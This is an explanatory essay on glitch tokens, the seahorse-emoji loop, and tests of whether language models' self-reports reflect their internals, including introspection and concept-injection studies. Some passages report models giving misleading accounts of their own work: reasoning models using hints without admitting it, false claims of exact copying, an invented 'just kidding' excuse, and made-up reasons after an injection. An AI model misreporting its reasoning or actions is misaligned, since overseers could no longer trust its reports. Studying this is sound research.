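In early 2023, older GPT-3 models and the ChatGPT of the time could not repeat the token " SolidGoldMagikarp" (with a space in front) and wrote "distribute" instead. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, found the token while clustering a model's token embeddings and looking up the token nearest to the centre of each cluster. ChatGPT stopped doing this within weeks, but other models have similar problems. *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* (2025), a post by a LessWrong user called henry, catalogues many such "glitch tokens",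 and *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) cites user reports of them in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.

The usual explanation is that developers build the vocabulary before they train the model, often from different text. A username common in the vocabulary text gets its own token, but if it is missing from the training text, the model learns almost nothing about that token. The evidence for this is good. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) confirmed " SolidGoldMagikarp" as under-trained in GPT-J and Phi-2, which use GPT-2's vocabulary, but not in GPT-2 itself.

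### Three faults and four tests

Most models have two vectors for each token, an input embedding for reading it and a row of the output matrix $W_U$ for writing it. (Some models use one vector for both.) A failure to repeat a token could come from an untrained input embedding, an untrained output row, or a missing link between two well-trained vectors. Asking the model to spell the token, say what it means, and produce it from a description should help to separate these faults. The architecture suggests the following results:

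| Fault | Repeat | Spell | Give the meaning | Produce from a description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input embedding untrained | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Output row untrained | succeeds in smaller tokens | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds in smaller tokens |
| Both untrained | fails | fails | fails | at best succeeds in smaller tokens |
| Link missing | fails | fails, or spells another word | succeeds | succeeds |

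If a token's input embedding is untrained, the later layers can't identify the token, so every task that starts from it fails. An untrained output row only stops the model from writing the string as that single token. The model can still write the string in pieces, or spell it out, because letters have their own tokens.

A researcher can't distinguish an untrained input embedding from a fault in both the input and output vectors by reading the replies alone, because the right name may appear in either case. The researcher has to see which tokens the model used to write the name. The two faults nearly always occur together, since the model first predicts each word of the training text and then receives it as input. The exceptions are control markers that appear only in inputs. In AI21's Jamba model, Land and Bartolo found clear signs of training for the marker that opens a text, yet the model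 never gave it a probability above about $10^{-8}$ as output.

The GPT-3 replies are consistent with an untrained input embedding, whether or not the output row was also untrained. Rumbelow and Watkins asked only for repetition, but the replies often gave spellings and meanings as well, and these were wrong too. For example, one model spelled out "S-I-N-G-U-R-I-D" when asked to repeat "SpaceEngineers".

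A comment under the DeepSeek post reports that the model keeps identifying the token "_POSTSUPERSCRIPT" as the symbol "^", a common way to write a superscript. The model apparently has the token's meaning but can't reproduce the string.

Many of DeepSeek's tokens fall between the rows of the table. "Kasarangang" means "moderate" in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines. DeepSeek tends to read it as another word beginning with K, or as "temperature" or "°C". henry attributes the last two to Cebuano Wikipedia, which often uses the word to describe temperatures. So the embedding seems to carry a first letter and a topic, but not the word. At the other extreme, the model reads "referentziak" as any word that would fit the context, as nothing at all, or as a copy of the previous word.

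A model can also appear to pass the meaning test by guessing from context. When asked "Who is John Nameeee?", where "Nameeee" is a glitch token, DeepSeek gave answers about John McCain and John the Baptist. Those are sensible guesses from the word "John", but a researcher who had asked only this question might think the model recognised a surname.

### Finding under-trained tokens in the weights

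Training leaves a different mark on each of a token's two vectors. Suppose the final vector, after rescaling, is $h$, the model gives token $t$ the probability $p_t$, and $y_t$ is 1 if $t$ is the correct next token and 0 otherwise. With the standard loss $\mathcal{L}$ for next-token prediction, the gradient for the token's output row is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_U[t]} = (p_t - y_t)\,h.$$

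For a token that never appears, $y_t$ is always 0, so every training step pushes its output row a little further away from $h$. The rows of all unused tokens get similar pushes, so they end up pointing in a similar direction. Training therefore changes these "untrained" rows a good deal, but only in ways that make their tokens less likely.

The input embedding of an unused token gets no gradient at all. Many developers also apply weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ the strength of the decay, the embedding after $n$ steps is

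$$e_n = (1 - \eta\lambda)^n\, e_0.$$

With $\eta = 0.0003$, $\lambda = 0.1$ and 100,000 steps, about 5% of its original length remains.

Land and Bartolo rank tokens by the length of their input embeddings. If a model uses the same vector for a token's input and output embeddings, they instead rank tokens by how close the vector's direction is to that of the average vector for tokens known to be unused. They then test the most suspicious 2% with three prompts that should make the model repeat the token. They count a token as confirmed if its probability stays below 1% at each of the first three output positions under all three prompts.

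Land and Bartolo checked this shortcut on the open model OLMo v1.7 by running the prompts on all 49,575 eligible tokens. They found 191 failures, 175 of which (92%) were among the 993 most suspicious tokens. But more than four fifths of those suspicious tokens passed, so a short embedding is a reason to test a token rather than proof of a fault. Embedding length is also uninformative for some models. The first version of OLMo had no weight decay, so Land and Bartolo had to use its output rows instead.

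The number of confirmed tokens depends heavily on how well the vocabulary matches the training text. GPT-NeoX, whose developers used the same dataset to build the vocabulary and train the model, had 10 confirmed tokens out of 993 tested. GPT-J had 200 out of 999, and Qwen1.5 32B, whose vocabulary extends one from OpenAI, had 2,450 out of 2,966.

### Why the repetition test is fragile

A repetition test can miss a token with an untrained vector, and a model can fail the test for unrelated reasons. Henry put each of 70,698 DeepSeek tokens in quotation marks and asked the model to repeat it. As the comment about "_POSTSUPERSCRIPT" notes, the quotation marks change how the tokenizer splits the text, so this token arrives as several ordinary ones and is never tested. Land and Bartolo mention models so biased towards English that they translate a foreign word instead of repeating it. *GlitchMiner*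 (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) counts a token as a glitch only if it fails under three different prompts, because a single prompt can produce false positives.

Word fragments are a larger source of confusion. Rumbelow and Watkins tested all 50,257 tokens in the GPT-3 vocabulary and found 374 that the models couldn't repeat. They classed about 133 as truly weird and 241 as "merely confused". Most of the confused tokens were pieces of familiar words, such as "ysics", which ChatGPT repeated as "physics". ChatGPT could easily write "ysics" as part of something longer, so the token's output row evidently worked. DeepSeek likewise turns "etheless" into "nonetheless".

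*Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) suggests a reason. It finds that later layers lose information about the individual tokens of a word or name, and proposes that the model is replacing them with a representation of the whole. If a lone "ysics" triggers the same process, the model would represent "physics" well but lose the fragment. When asked to spell or define "ysics", it should then spell or define "physics", whereas a model with an untrained input embedding for "ysics" should give answers that have little to do with the string.

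Some fragments are untrained, though. The tokenizer forms " TheNitrome" as an intermediate step in building the longer token " TheNitromeFan", and if it nearly always goes on to form the longer token, the shorter one almost never reaches the model. Knowing that a token is a fragment therefore doesn't identify the fault, and the researcher has to look at the embedding or at the kind of wrong answer.

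Adding more tests can make the identification of glitch tokens less accurate if failing any one test is enough to count. Tang and colleagues asked models to repeat each token, spell it and count its characters, and called it a glitch token if the model failed at any of these. By this standard, 22,026 of the 128,256 tokens in Llama 3.1 8B are glitch tokens. Land and Bartolo had confirmed 556 in Llama 3 8B, which has a vocabulary of the same size. The first count is about forty times higher, probably mostly because it includes well-trained tokens whose spelling the model hasn't learned. The model receives "Infrastructure" as one vector, so it has to learn the spelling from elsewhere.

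Tang and colleagues also tried a repair that can test whether the fault is on the input side. They gave the model the same text split into different tokens, without changing the weights, and this fixed 85.10% of glitch tokens across ten models. Spelling and counting never require the model to output the glitch token itself, so if the new split fixes those tasks, the fault was probably on the input side. Success at repetition is less informative, because the model can now copy the pieces one by one, which avoids both the old token's embedding and its output row.

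Some of the gain may come from smaller pieces making spelling and counting easier, especially as Tang and colleagues searched for the best split for each token (although they reported results on prompts not used in the search). But splitting does not always help. When they removed the last merging step for every glitch token, without any search, 40.73% of the glitch tokens in Qwen3.8-27B started to pass, while 6.48% of its normal tokens started to fail, including "Infrastructure", which now reached the model in three pieces.

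### The seahorse emoji

A glitch token is in the vocabulary, but the model has learned nothing about it. The seahorse emoji is the opposite case, because models have learned plenty about seahorses and emoji, but no seahorse emoji exists for them to output. In September 2025, users noticed that ChatGPT repeatedly said the emoji existed, printed a different animal, retracted it and tried again, sometimes at great length.

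Unicode has never included a seahorse emoji, though many people remember using one. Sephton (2026), in *Long time no sea*, found a seahorse in the manual of a Japanese word processor from 1988, but none in the early phone emoji sets or in Unicode. *llms and the seahorse emoji* (2025) quotes the AI researcher Theia Vogel, who suggests that models may have picked up the false memory from people, or may have generalised from the other sea animals that have emoji.

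Vogel (2025), in *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?*, used the logit lens to examine what happens before the wrong emoji appears. The resulting account is that the network builds a vector amounting to "seahorse" plus "emoji", just as it would build "fish" plus "emoji" for a fish. The output layer then compares this vector with each of its rows. In Brian Huang's version, quoted in Science Surf's *Is there a seahorse emoji?* (2025), it picks the closest token, such as a fish.

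A toy example shows why a near miss wins. Let a vector have one coordinate each for "sea creature", "horse" and "emoji", and let the network arrive at $h = (1, 1, 1)$. The score of each token is the dot product of its row with $h$:

| Token | Row | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The word "seahorse" | (1, 1, −1) | 1 |
| Fish emoji | (1, 0, 1) | 2 |
| Horse emoji | (0, 1, 1) | 2 |
| Seahorse emoji, if there were one | (1, 1, 1) | 3 |

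The softmax function has to share out all the probability among tokens that exist, so the fish and the horse take what the seahorse would have had. (Real emoji often take several tokens, which stand for parts of a character code. The vocabulary could probably spell out a code for a seahorse if Unicode had assigned one.)

The logit lens is not well suited to this purpose because it translates every state into tokens from the model's own vocabulary. It can show words like "seahorse" ranking highly where an emoji is about to appear, but it can't display a seahorse emoji, so the state combining "seahorse" and "emoji" is an inference. One could test this inference by adding a row to the output matrix, built from the vector for the word "seahorse" and the average difference between the vectors for other animals' emoji and those for their names. If the account is right, the model should choose the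 new row and stop apologising.

The model attempted the seahorse emoji only because its stored knowledge wrongly included one, although this looks like a production failure because a reasonable internal state leads to the wrong symbol. Correcting that knowledge seems to be enough to prevent the loop. In Opper's *Is there a seahorse emoji?*, all five newer models, including GPT-5.4, answered that there isn't one, even though their output layers still have no seahorse emoji.

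### What the models say about these failures

Some replies to glitch tokens sound like accurate descriptions of a faulty input, but the match may be coincidental. GPT-3 often answered with "I can't hear you" or "I don't understand", which roughly fit an input whose embedding is untrained. Similar prompts also produced insults and "You are not authorized to access this information." A model that draws on a range of stock replies to a failed conversation will sometimes produce one that fits.

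Land and Bartolo asked commercial models to put a list of strange strings on separate lines without changing any of them. One reply included a warning that the second and third strings were identical to the first. The strings were different, but two untrained tokens can have nearly the same embedding, so the warning may have accurately described what reached the later layers. Other replies contained altered strings and a claim that they had been copied exactly. OpenAI's models from before GPT-4o often couldn't distinguish the original strings from their own incorrect copies. A claim of exact copying is useless for diagnosis here, because the model would presumably produce the same claim if the copy were perfect.

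With the seahorse emoji, models are much better at describing what they have just printed. In a transcript from late 2025 published by Artificial Analysis, the model prints one animal after another and rejects most of them, at one point correctly identifying a blowfish. Once the model has printed a wrong emoji, it receives that emoji as ordinary input with a well-trained embedding. It can then recognise the emoji without access to the step that went wrong, just as anyone reading the transcript could.

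The same model then writes that it was "just kidding" and gives the seahorse's code as U+1F9AB, which is the code for the beaver. A joke would imply that the model had the right emoji and withheld it, but no seahorse emoji exists.

Correct explanations have become hard to interpret as well. When ChatGPT was still looping, heise online's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji* reported that Gemini and Meta AI gave the right answer and had information about the blog post on the phenomenon. A model that now describes a "seahorse plus emoji" vector may be repeating Vogel. A fairer test would use an under-trained token that nobody has written about, which Land and Bartolo's method can find in any model with public weights.

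## When a model's report about itself counts as evidence

The model that claimed to be "just kidding" about the seahorse emoji gave a reason for its behaviour that can't have been the real one. People do this too, and *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes cases where they confidently gave reasons for choices that had other causes. In one experiment, shoppers judged which of several identical pairs of stockings was best, and tended to pick the pair furthest to the right. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when asked. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people in such cases rely on general beliefs about why anyone would make that choice, which an onlooker could do just as well.

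A language model can guess at plausible explanations for its own behaviour because its training text contains many examples of people explaining themselves. A plausible self-report is therefore weak evidence about a faulty stage unless there is reason to think the report depends on what happened inside the network.

### What a report can be about

Self-reports differ in their subject, and so in how a researcher can check them. Here are four that a model might give about the blue banana:

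| Subject of the report | Example | What to check it against |
|---|---|---|
| What the model perceived | "The banana in the picture is blue." | The picture, and the activations at the image tokens |
| Its current state | "I'm undecided between blue and yellow." | The activations, and the probabilities of the two words |
| Why it answered as it did | "I said yellow because bananas are yellow." | What happens when someone changes the supposed cause |
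| What it did or would do | "I answered yellow." | The transcript, or a new run |

Anyone can check a model's report of what it did, so such a report rarely adds much. Reports of why it answered as it did would be the most useful for finding a fault, but they are hard to check because a claim about a cause is partly a claim about what would have happened without it. Reports of what it perceived come from a separate run, so they have the same weakness as the bounding boxes discussed earlier.

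### Four standards

*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) sets the most permissive standard, under which a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links that state to the report. One Google Gemini model's account of writing a poem about elephants failed this test. The account included reading the poem aloud several times, which the model had no means of doing, and most likely imitated human accounts of writing.

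Their positive example concerns temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. If $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, the token's probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},$$

so a high temperature gives unlikely words a better chance. At a low temperature, a Gemini model judged from the style of its own text that its temperature was relatively low. Comșa and Shanahan accept this as introspection, because the temperature affected the text and the text affected the report. (At a high temperature, the same prompt led the model to deny that it had such a setting.)

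In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) object with an example in which an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature. The person wakes, reads the thermometer and correctly reports a fever. The fever caused the report, but anyone else could have read the same thermometer. Song and colleagues therefore require introspection to be more reliable than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less.

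In one experiment, four GPT and Gemini models wrote a factual, neutral or crazy sentence about elephants or fictional creatures, at temperatures from 0 to 2, and then judged whether their temperature was high or low. They nearly always said it was high after a crazy sentence and low after a factual one, whatever the real setting. Neither the models that wrote the sentences nor other models judging the same sentences did better than chance.

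These results are a problem for the temperature example, but they don't really distinguish the two definitions. A report that is right only as often as chance isn't accurate, so it also fails Comșa and Shanahan's test. The comparison was still fair. Temperature acts after the last layer, so the activations don't record it directly, but a model could in principle detect that it had written words to which it had given a low probability, whereas another model would have to estimate those probabilities. The four models apparently didn't use this advantage.

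Jack Lindsey sets four conditions in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*:

- Accuracy. The description must be true.
- Grounding. It must depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different description. A model that calls itself a transformer because its training data did so is accurate without being grounded.
- Internality. The state must not influence the report through the model's own output. This excludes the temperature example, and also a model that works out from its strange replies that a user has tricked it into breaking its rules.
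- Metacognitive representation. The network must represent the fact that it is in this state, and not merely turn the state into words.

Lindsey explains the last condition with a thought experiment. Someone asks a model what it is thinking about while stimulating neurons that push it to say "love". The model starts with "I am thinking about", as it would have anyway, and the next word is "love". The report is true and has an internal cause, but the network did not represent the thought as a thought before producing the word. Lindsey concedes that his experiments provide only indirect evidence for this condition.

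In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) say introspection requires privileged access and "second-order computation", meaning that the report comes from a representation about another representation. Reading a state isn't enough, because every layer reads activations. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation vector exceeds a certain length. If tampering lengthens the vector, the rule will reliably detect tampering without monitoring the state as such. The rule could behave exactly like a genuine monitor, and they say they have no direct test to distinguish the two.

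### What locating a stage requires

In Lindsey's thought experiment, the word "love" is good evidence that the concept was active, even though the report fails his last condition for introspection because it expresses the state without representing it as a state. Such a first-order readout can help locate a fault whether or not it counts as introspection.

Suppose that a model has answered "yellow" and we want to know whether this was an override or an encoding failure. Asked again, it reports that it saw blue. If $R$ is this report, the odds become

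$$\frac{P(\text{override}\mid R)}{P(\text{encoding failure}\mid R)} = \frac{P(R\mid \text{override})}{P(R\mid \text{encoding failure})}\times\frac{P(\text{override})}{P(\text{encoding failure})}.$$

Suppose the model reports seeing blue after 80% of overrides and 20% of encoding failures. The report then multiplies the odds of an override, relative to an encoding failure, by four. If the rate is 80% after both, perhaps because the follow-up question suggests that something is odd about the banana, the report doesn't help distinguish them. This calculation uses the two rates and makes no reference to second-order representation. Researchers can estimate the rates only from cases where they know the failing stage by other means.

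A report therefore has to be grounded in the specific stage it describes. If a model says it saw yellow because it has just answered "yellow", its report is grounded in the answer rather than in perception. Similarly, Singh and colleagues' length rule would falsely report tampering if an unusual prompt lengthened the vector. A researcher who relies on a first-order readout needs to know which cue it follows and whether that cue still corresponds to the state under new conditions.

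A model's report about itself adds more evidence if the model has privileged access to the state it describes. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which a person can notice without observing their own behaviour. A report that contains only what anyone could infer from the prompt and the reply may be correct, but a researcher could have reached the same conclusion without asking the model.

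Self-reports have to meet an even higher standard when researchers have access to the activations. Running a trained probe takes one weighted sum, which is far less computation than having the model write a report. By Song and colleagues' rule, such a probe could easily outperform the self-report. Reports seem most useful when a model's weights are private or nobody knows what to probe for.

### Reports of why the model answered

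Researchers can test a model's explanation directly when they already know something about the mechanism. The standard example is Claude's account of adding 36 and 59, which described carrying the 1, while Anthropic's trace showed two parallel paths. The sum was correct, but that didn't show whether the explanation was accurate. Many people could truthfully have given the same explanation, as one would expect if it came from text about arithmetic.

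An easier test is to put a known cause in the prompt. The researcher asks a question with and without a hint towards one answer, then checks whether the model's explanation mentions the hint. Anthropic's researchers did this in 2025 with reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, and found that the models often used a hint without mentioning it. The test needs repeated runs because some answers would switch even without the hint. If 30% of answers switch to the hinted option, and 5% would have switched anyway, about a sixth of the switches have nothing to do with the hint. Leaving out a cause is also a lesser failure than naming a false one, since the model might have mentioned the hint if asked.

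Both tests look for failures. The best positive evidence comes from Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, who gave models new preferences and asked them to describe these. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo. Each character had five random weights between −100 and 100, one for each feature of the options, and preferred the option with the higher value of

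$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i x_i,$$

where $w_i$ is the weight on feature $i$ (ceiling height, for example) and $x_i$ is the option's rescaled value on it. The models saw 50 choices per character and never saw the weights.

Plunkett and colleagues then estimated the weights behind each model's new choices and, in separate conversations, asked the model how heavily it was weighting each feature. The reported and estimated weights correlated at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. A correlation of 0.54 accounts for about 29% of the variation, so the reports were informative but imprecise.

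The controls in this experiment are good. Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones, so models couldn't guess his preferences from common sense, and the untrained models' reports correlated with the trained models' weights at only 0.10 and −0.01. The separate conversations prevented a model from inferring its weights from its earlier choices. Training on examples of correct reports raised the correlations between the trained models' reports and their weights to 0.74 and 0.75 for characters that those examples didn't cover. It also raised the correlations for preferences the models already had, from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70.

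Even so, the reports may not come from the process that makes the choice. While learning to choose like Macbeth, the model could also have stored a description of Macbeth's tastes, and its reports could be based on that description rather than on whatever drives its choices. Singh and colleagues write that Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

It's also unclear whether the reports would pass Song and colleagues' test. Plunkett and colleagues averaged ten reports per character. An outsider could use the same number of prompts to ask the model for choices, then estimate the five weights from those. This might well work better, especially if the outsider could see the probability of each choice.

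Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, tested whether the reports are grounded. They trained an open model, Qwen3-32B, on the same kind of choices and saved copies during training. In an early copy, the weights behind the model's choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended weights, but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with the weights it was using. In a later copy, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although the training examples included no requests for reports. The early copy shows that a preference can govern a model's choices well before the model can describe it.

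Atkinson and colleagues trained 32 pairs of models on top of these two copies, each pair on one new character. Both models in a pair chose well, but only the one built on the later copy reported accurately. They estimated how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to choosing and to reporting, and compared the two patterns. The average similarity was 0.34 in the models that reported accurately and 0.08 in the others, where 1 would mean identical patterns. They also switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the models on the other. The models that reported accurately needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than the others to recover a given share of the full effect.

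This is good evidence that accurate reports and choices partly share a cause. It's less clear that the shared cause makes the reports accurate. In this comparison, every accurate reporter was built on the later copy and every inaccurate one on the early copy, so the longer training could have produced the shared cause and the accuracy separately. The two groups' similarity scores also overlapped, so a low score doesn't show that a particular model's reports are wrong. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate reporter with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", whose reports are true but don't come from the process they describe.

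### Reports of what the model would do or did

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, asked models to predict features of their own replies, such as the second character. They trained each model on 30,000 such questions about its own behaviour, and trained a second model on the same questions about the first. If the first model had only learned regularities from these examples, the second should have learned them too.

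On new tasks, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time. GPT-4o, generally the stronger model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly only 31.8% of the time, and more training data raised this to at most 35.2%. GPT-4o also predicted its own behaviour better than Llama did, scoring 49.4% to Llama's 36.6%. Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, although it had received no new training in self-prediction.

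The ability is narrow. Before training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. After training, they still did no better than this when predicting features of longer replies, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write. They also had no advantage over outsiders on some questions. Llama correctly predicted whether it would give in to pressure to change its answer 74.5% of the time, but GPT-4o correctly predicted this about Llama 76.5% of the time.

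*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises the more basic objection that a model may predict itself better than another model does only because the two have different training data or learn differently. This implies that the choice of outside model matters a good deal. Testing in both directions rules out the explanation that one model is just more capable, but it doesn't remove the other differences between Llama and GPT-4o. Comparing Llama with a slightly altered copy of itself would be a stricter test.

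Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves, by working out the reply internally and then reading off the property they were asked about. This would explain why they have trouble with long replies, which don't fit into a single pass through the layers. Such self-simulation would count as privileged access but would do little to locate a fault. A model that fails to encode that a banana is blue would fail again in its simulation, and would correctly predict that it will say "yellow". A model in which stored knowledge overrides the blue would correctly predict the same answer. Whether models have privileged access without special training is still disputed, and *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) takes no position on it.

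Models can also report on what they have already done. In psychology, reality monitoring is the ability to tell whether a memory comes from perception or imagination. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) adapted a test of this ability for six open models. The model either received a pair of words and repeated the second, or received one word and made up a partner for it. It then reported whether the second word had come from outside or from itself.

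When this question followed straight away, all six models correctly identified every word they had made up. But the exchange was still in the context, so the models could look up the answer, as could anyone else reading the transcript. A perfect score also makes signal detection analysis useless here. Let $H$ be the share of the model's own words that it calls its own. If $H$ is stuck at its maximum for every model, the formulas for sensitivity and criterion give

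$$c = \frac{d'}{2} - z(H),$$

where $z(H)$ is a constant that depends only on how the researcher corrects for the perfect score. The two measures then contain the same information, and both depend only on how often the model claims a word that came from outside. Ranjan and colleagues accordingly say that $d'$ doesn't measure real discrimination in this experiment.

Some errors on words from outside began before the model judged where the word came from. In the version of the experiment that gave each question a separate turn, Gemma 3 12B failed on 15 of 144 trials to repeat the word it had received. The published percentages imply that it claimed the word as its own on all 15. Ranjan and colleagues count these answers as wrong, but if the model had replaced the word it received with one of its own, "from myself" was arguably correct.

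In a second experiment, the models went through 10 or 20 pairs before any questions about source. They now attributed 76.3% of the outside words correctly but only 38.5% of their own. This gap largely reflects a preference for answering "from outside" rather than a particular weakness in recognising their own words. Treating the averages as the scores of a single observer gives $d' = 0.42$ and $c = 0.51$. When the models received feedback on whether each answer was right, the two percentages became 56.5 and 56.7, which gives $d' = 0.33$ and $c = 0.00$. On average, feedback removed the preference without improving discrimination.

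The models differed widely around this average. With the shorter list and feedback, Llama 3.3 70B reached a $d'$ of 2.28, while Gemma 3 12B fell to −0.95, meaning that it tended to give the wrong source. Llama's confidence also became misleading, since it was typically more confident when it was wrong than when it was right. None of this required privileged access, because the transcript still recorded where each word came from, unless the software's default length limit had cut off the earliest pairs.

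### Reports of the model's current state

Reports about activations seem to offer a more direct test, because the transcript doesn't contain the activations. Li Ji-An and colleagues (2025) ran a model on sentences about everyday conduct, such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried", and labelled each sentence by where the model's activations fell along a given direction in activation space. They then showed the model a series of these labelled sentences and asked it to label new ones. It did better than chance, which they took as evidence that it can monitor its own activations.

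To test whether the sentences alone were enough to predict the labels, Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on only the tokens' input embeddings. For labels based on the direction along which the activations varied most, the classifiers matched or beat Llama 3.1 8B with the same number of examples.

They found the same in an experiment by Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026), in which the prompt contradicts a fact the model knows, for instance by placing Rome in the role of France's capital. The original researchers measured how strongly the network represented each of the two competing answers across its layers, sorted each measure into three classes, and asked the model to predict the class. Singh and colleagues gave their classifiers only the embeddings of two names from each question:

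| Model and answer measured | Model's own accuracy | Classifier given "France" and "Rome" | Classifier given "Paris" and "Rome" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, known answer | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3 70B, answer in the prompt | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 3 27B, known answer | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 3 27B, answer in the prompt | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.48 |

The classifiers had no access to the rest of the prompt, so they had no information about the conflict between the two answers. Singh and colleagues suspect the classifiers relied on something as simple as how common each name is.

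The comparison shows that the models' scores can be achieved without access to their activations, which is enough to undercut the original inference. It doesn't show that the models relied on the same cues as the classifiers, because some of these differences are within the margin of error and the classifiers probably had an advantage, since they could learn from up to 450 examples while the models were given 30.

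Singh and colleagues' other control is less decisive. They shuffled the moral labels before using them to find a direction in the activations, so the direction no longer corresponded to anything meaningful in the sentences. The model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always guessing the more common label. A model that relied on meaning would be expected to show this drop, but so might a model with some access to its activations, because an arbitrary direction may be hard to learn from a limited set of examples.

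No choice of labels can fully solve this problem. The prompt and the weights determine every activation in an ordinary run, so an outsider with enough computing power could always work out the label from the prompt. Concept injection avoids this by changing the activations while leaving the prompt unchanged.

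## Testing self-reports by altering activations

If injecting a concept into a model's activations makes the model name it more often while the prompt stays the same, the information must come from that change. It can still reach the self-report indirectly, because the injection also changes what the model writes, and the model can read its own words.

### How an injection works

Jack Lindsey's recipe in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* starts with a request to tell him about a word, such as "bread". He records the model's activations at one layer, at the last token before the reply, and subtracts the average for 100 other words:

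$$v_{\text{bread}} = h_{\text{bread}} - \frac{1}{100}\sum_{w} h_w.$$

The subtraction removes whatever the model represents for any request of this kind, and leaves a vector that roughly stands for bread. In a new conversation, he adds the vector at the same layer,

$$h'_t = h_t + \alpha\, v_{\text{bread}},$$

at every position $t$ from just before the question to the end of the reply. He tried strengths $\alpha$ of 1, 2, 4 and 8.

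The prompt explains that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into the model's mind and will do so on half of the trials. It then asks whether the model detects one and what it is about. Another Claude model grades the reply. To count as a hit, the reply must be coherent and must claim to notice an injected thought before naming the right concept. This order is required because a model with a strong bread vector will probably mention bread at some point, and could then infer from its own text that something is wrong. One reply counts as a miss because the model denied any injection, described its state as its "typical amphitheaters", remarked that this was odd and only then reported a thought about amphitheatres.

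If the injected concept is "ocean" and the model denies detecting a thought but then remarks on the calm ocean, the trial is also a miss. Incoherent replies are misses too, and they become common at high injection strengths. For example, a model injected with the vector for vegetables might just write "fruits and vegetables are good for me". A false positive is a claim to detect a thought on a trial without an injection.

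### How often Claude noticed

At the best layer, about two thirds of the way up the network, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 scored a hit on about 20% of trials. Some of the seven other production models also scored hits, but less often. None of the nine claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection. Models without post-training did no better than chance, because they often reported thoughts that nobody had injected.

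The 20% figure is rough. Lindsey ran 50 trials at each combination of layer and strength. Ten hits out of 50 give a 95% confidence interval of about 11 to 33%. Picking the best combination also tends to overstate the rate a little.

Lindsey's controls counted against two simple explanations for the hits. The first is that the vectors push the model towards "yes" in general, but they didn't make it say yes more often to 20 unrelated questions whose answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater. The second is that the bread vector, for example, makes the model tend to talk about bread, and claiming an injection is the easiest way to bring it up. Lindsey tested this by changing the prompt so that the model could talk about any concept even if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still detected 18% of the injections.

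Other results suggest that the model's ability to notice an injection doesn't depend much on the injection's meaning. Random vectors also led the model to claim an injected thought in 9 of 100 trials, though they had to be as long as a concept vector at strength 8. Subtracting a concept vector worked about as well as adding one, and the words the model then named followed no pattern.

The results also depended a good deal on the prompt. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 replies showed any sign of the injected concept.

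### Input, state and intended output

In a second experiment, Lindsey injected a concept over the tokens of an unrelated sentence. In one run he asked which word the model thought about when it read the sentence, and in another he asked it to repeat the sentence. To score the first answer, a grader picked the closest match from ten words, so guessing would be right 10% of the time. A model succeeded on a trial only if it named the concept in one run and copied the sentence exactly in the other. All nine models did this well above chance, and Opus 4 and 4.1 did best.

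So an injected concept needn't overwrite the model's record of what it read. Lindsey himself doesn't find this particularly surprising. The injection enters the network partway up, so the layers below it still hold the original words, and later positions can copy the sentence from there. But the experiment shows that the wording of a question can determine whether the model reports the original words or the injected concept. Tests of perception that ask a model to repeat or describe its input can therefore mislead, since a model can copy a sentence perfectly while its upper layers hold something else. The result is also fragile, since the Opus models did much worse without the instruction to answer immediately.

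The third experiment concerns the model's output. Lindsey again asked the model which word came to mind when it read a sentence, but he wrote its answer himself, with a random word such as "bread". He then asked whether the model had meant to say that. Models usually said, correctly, that it was an accident. When he injected the bread vector over the sentence, before the word "bread" appeared, Opus 4.1 called the word an accident much less often and sometimes made up a reason for having chosen it. Injecting a different concept did not have this effect, nor did injecting the bread vector after the word, over the follow-up question. The change was largest in Opus 4 and 4.1 and smaller in several other models.

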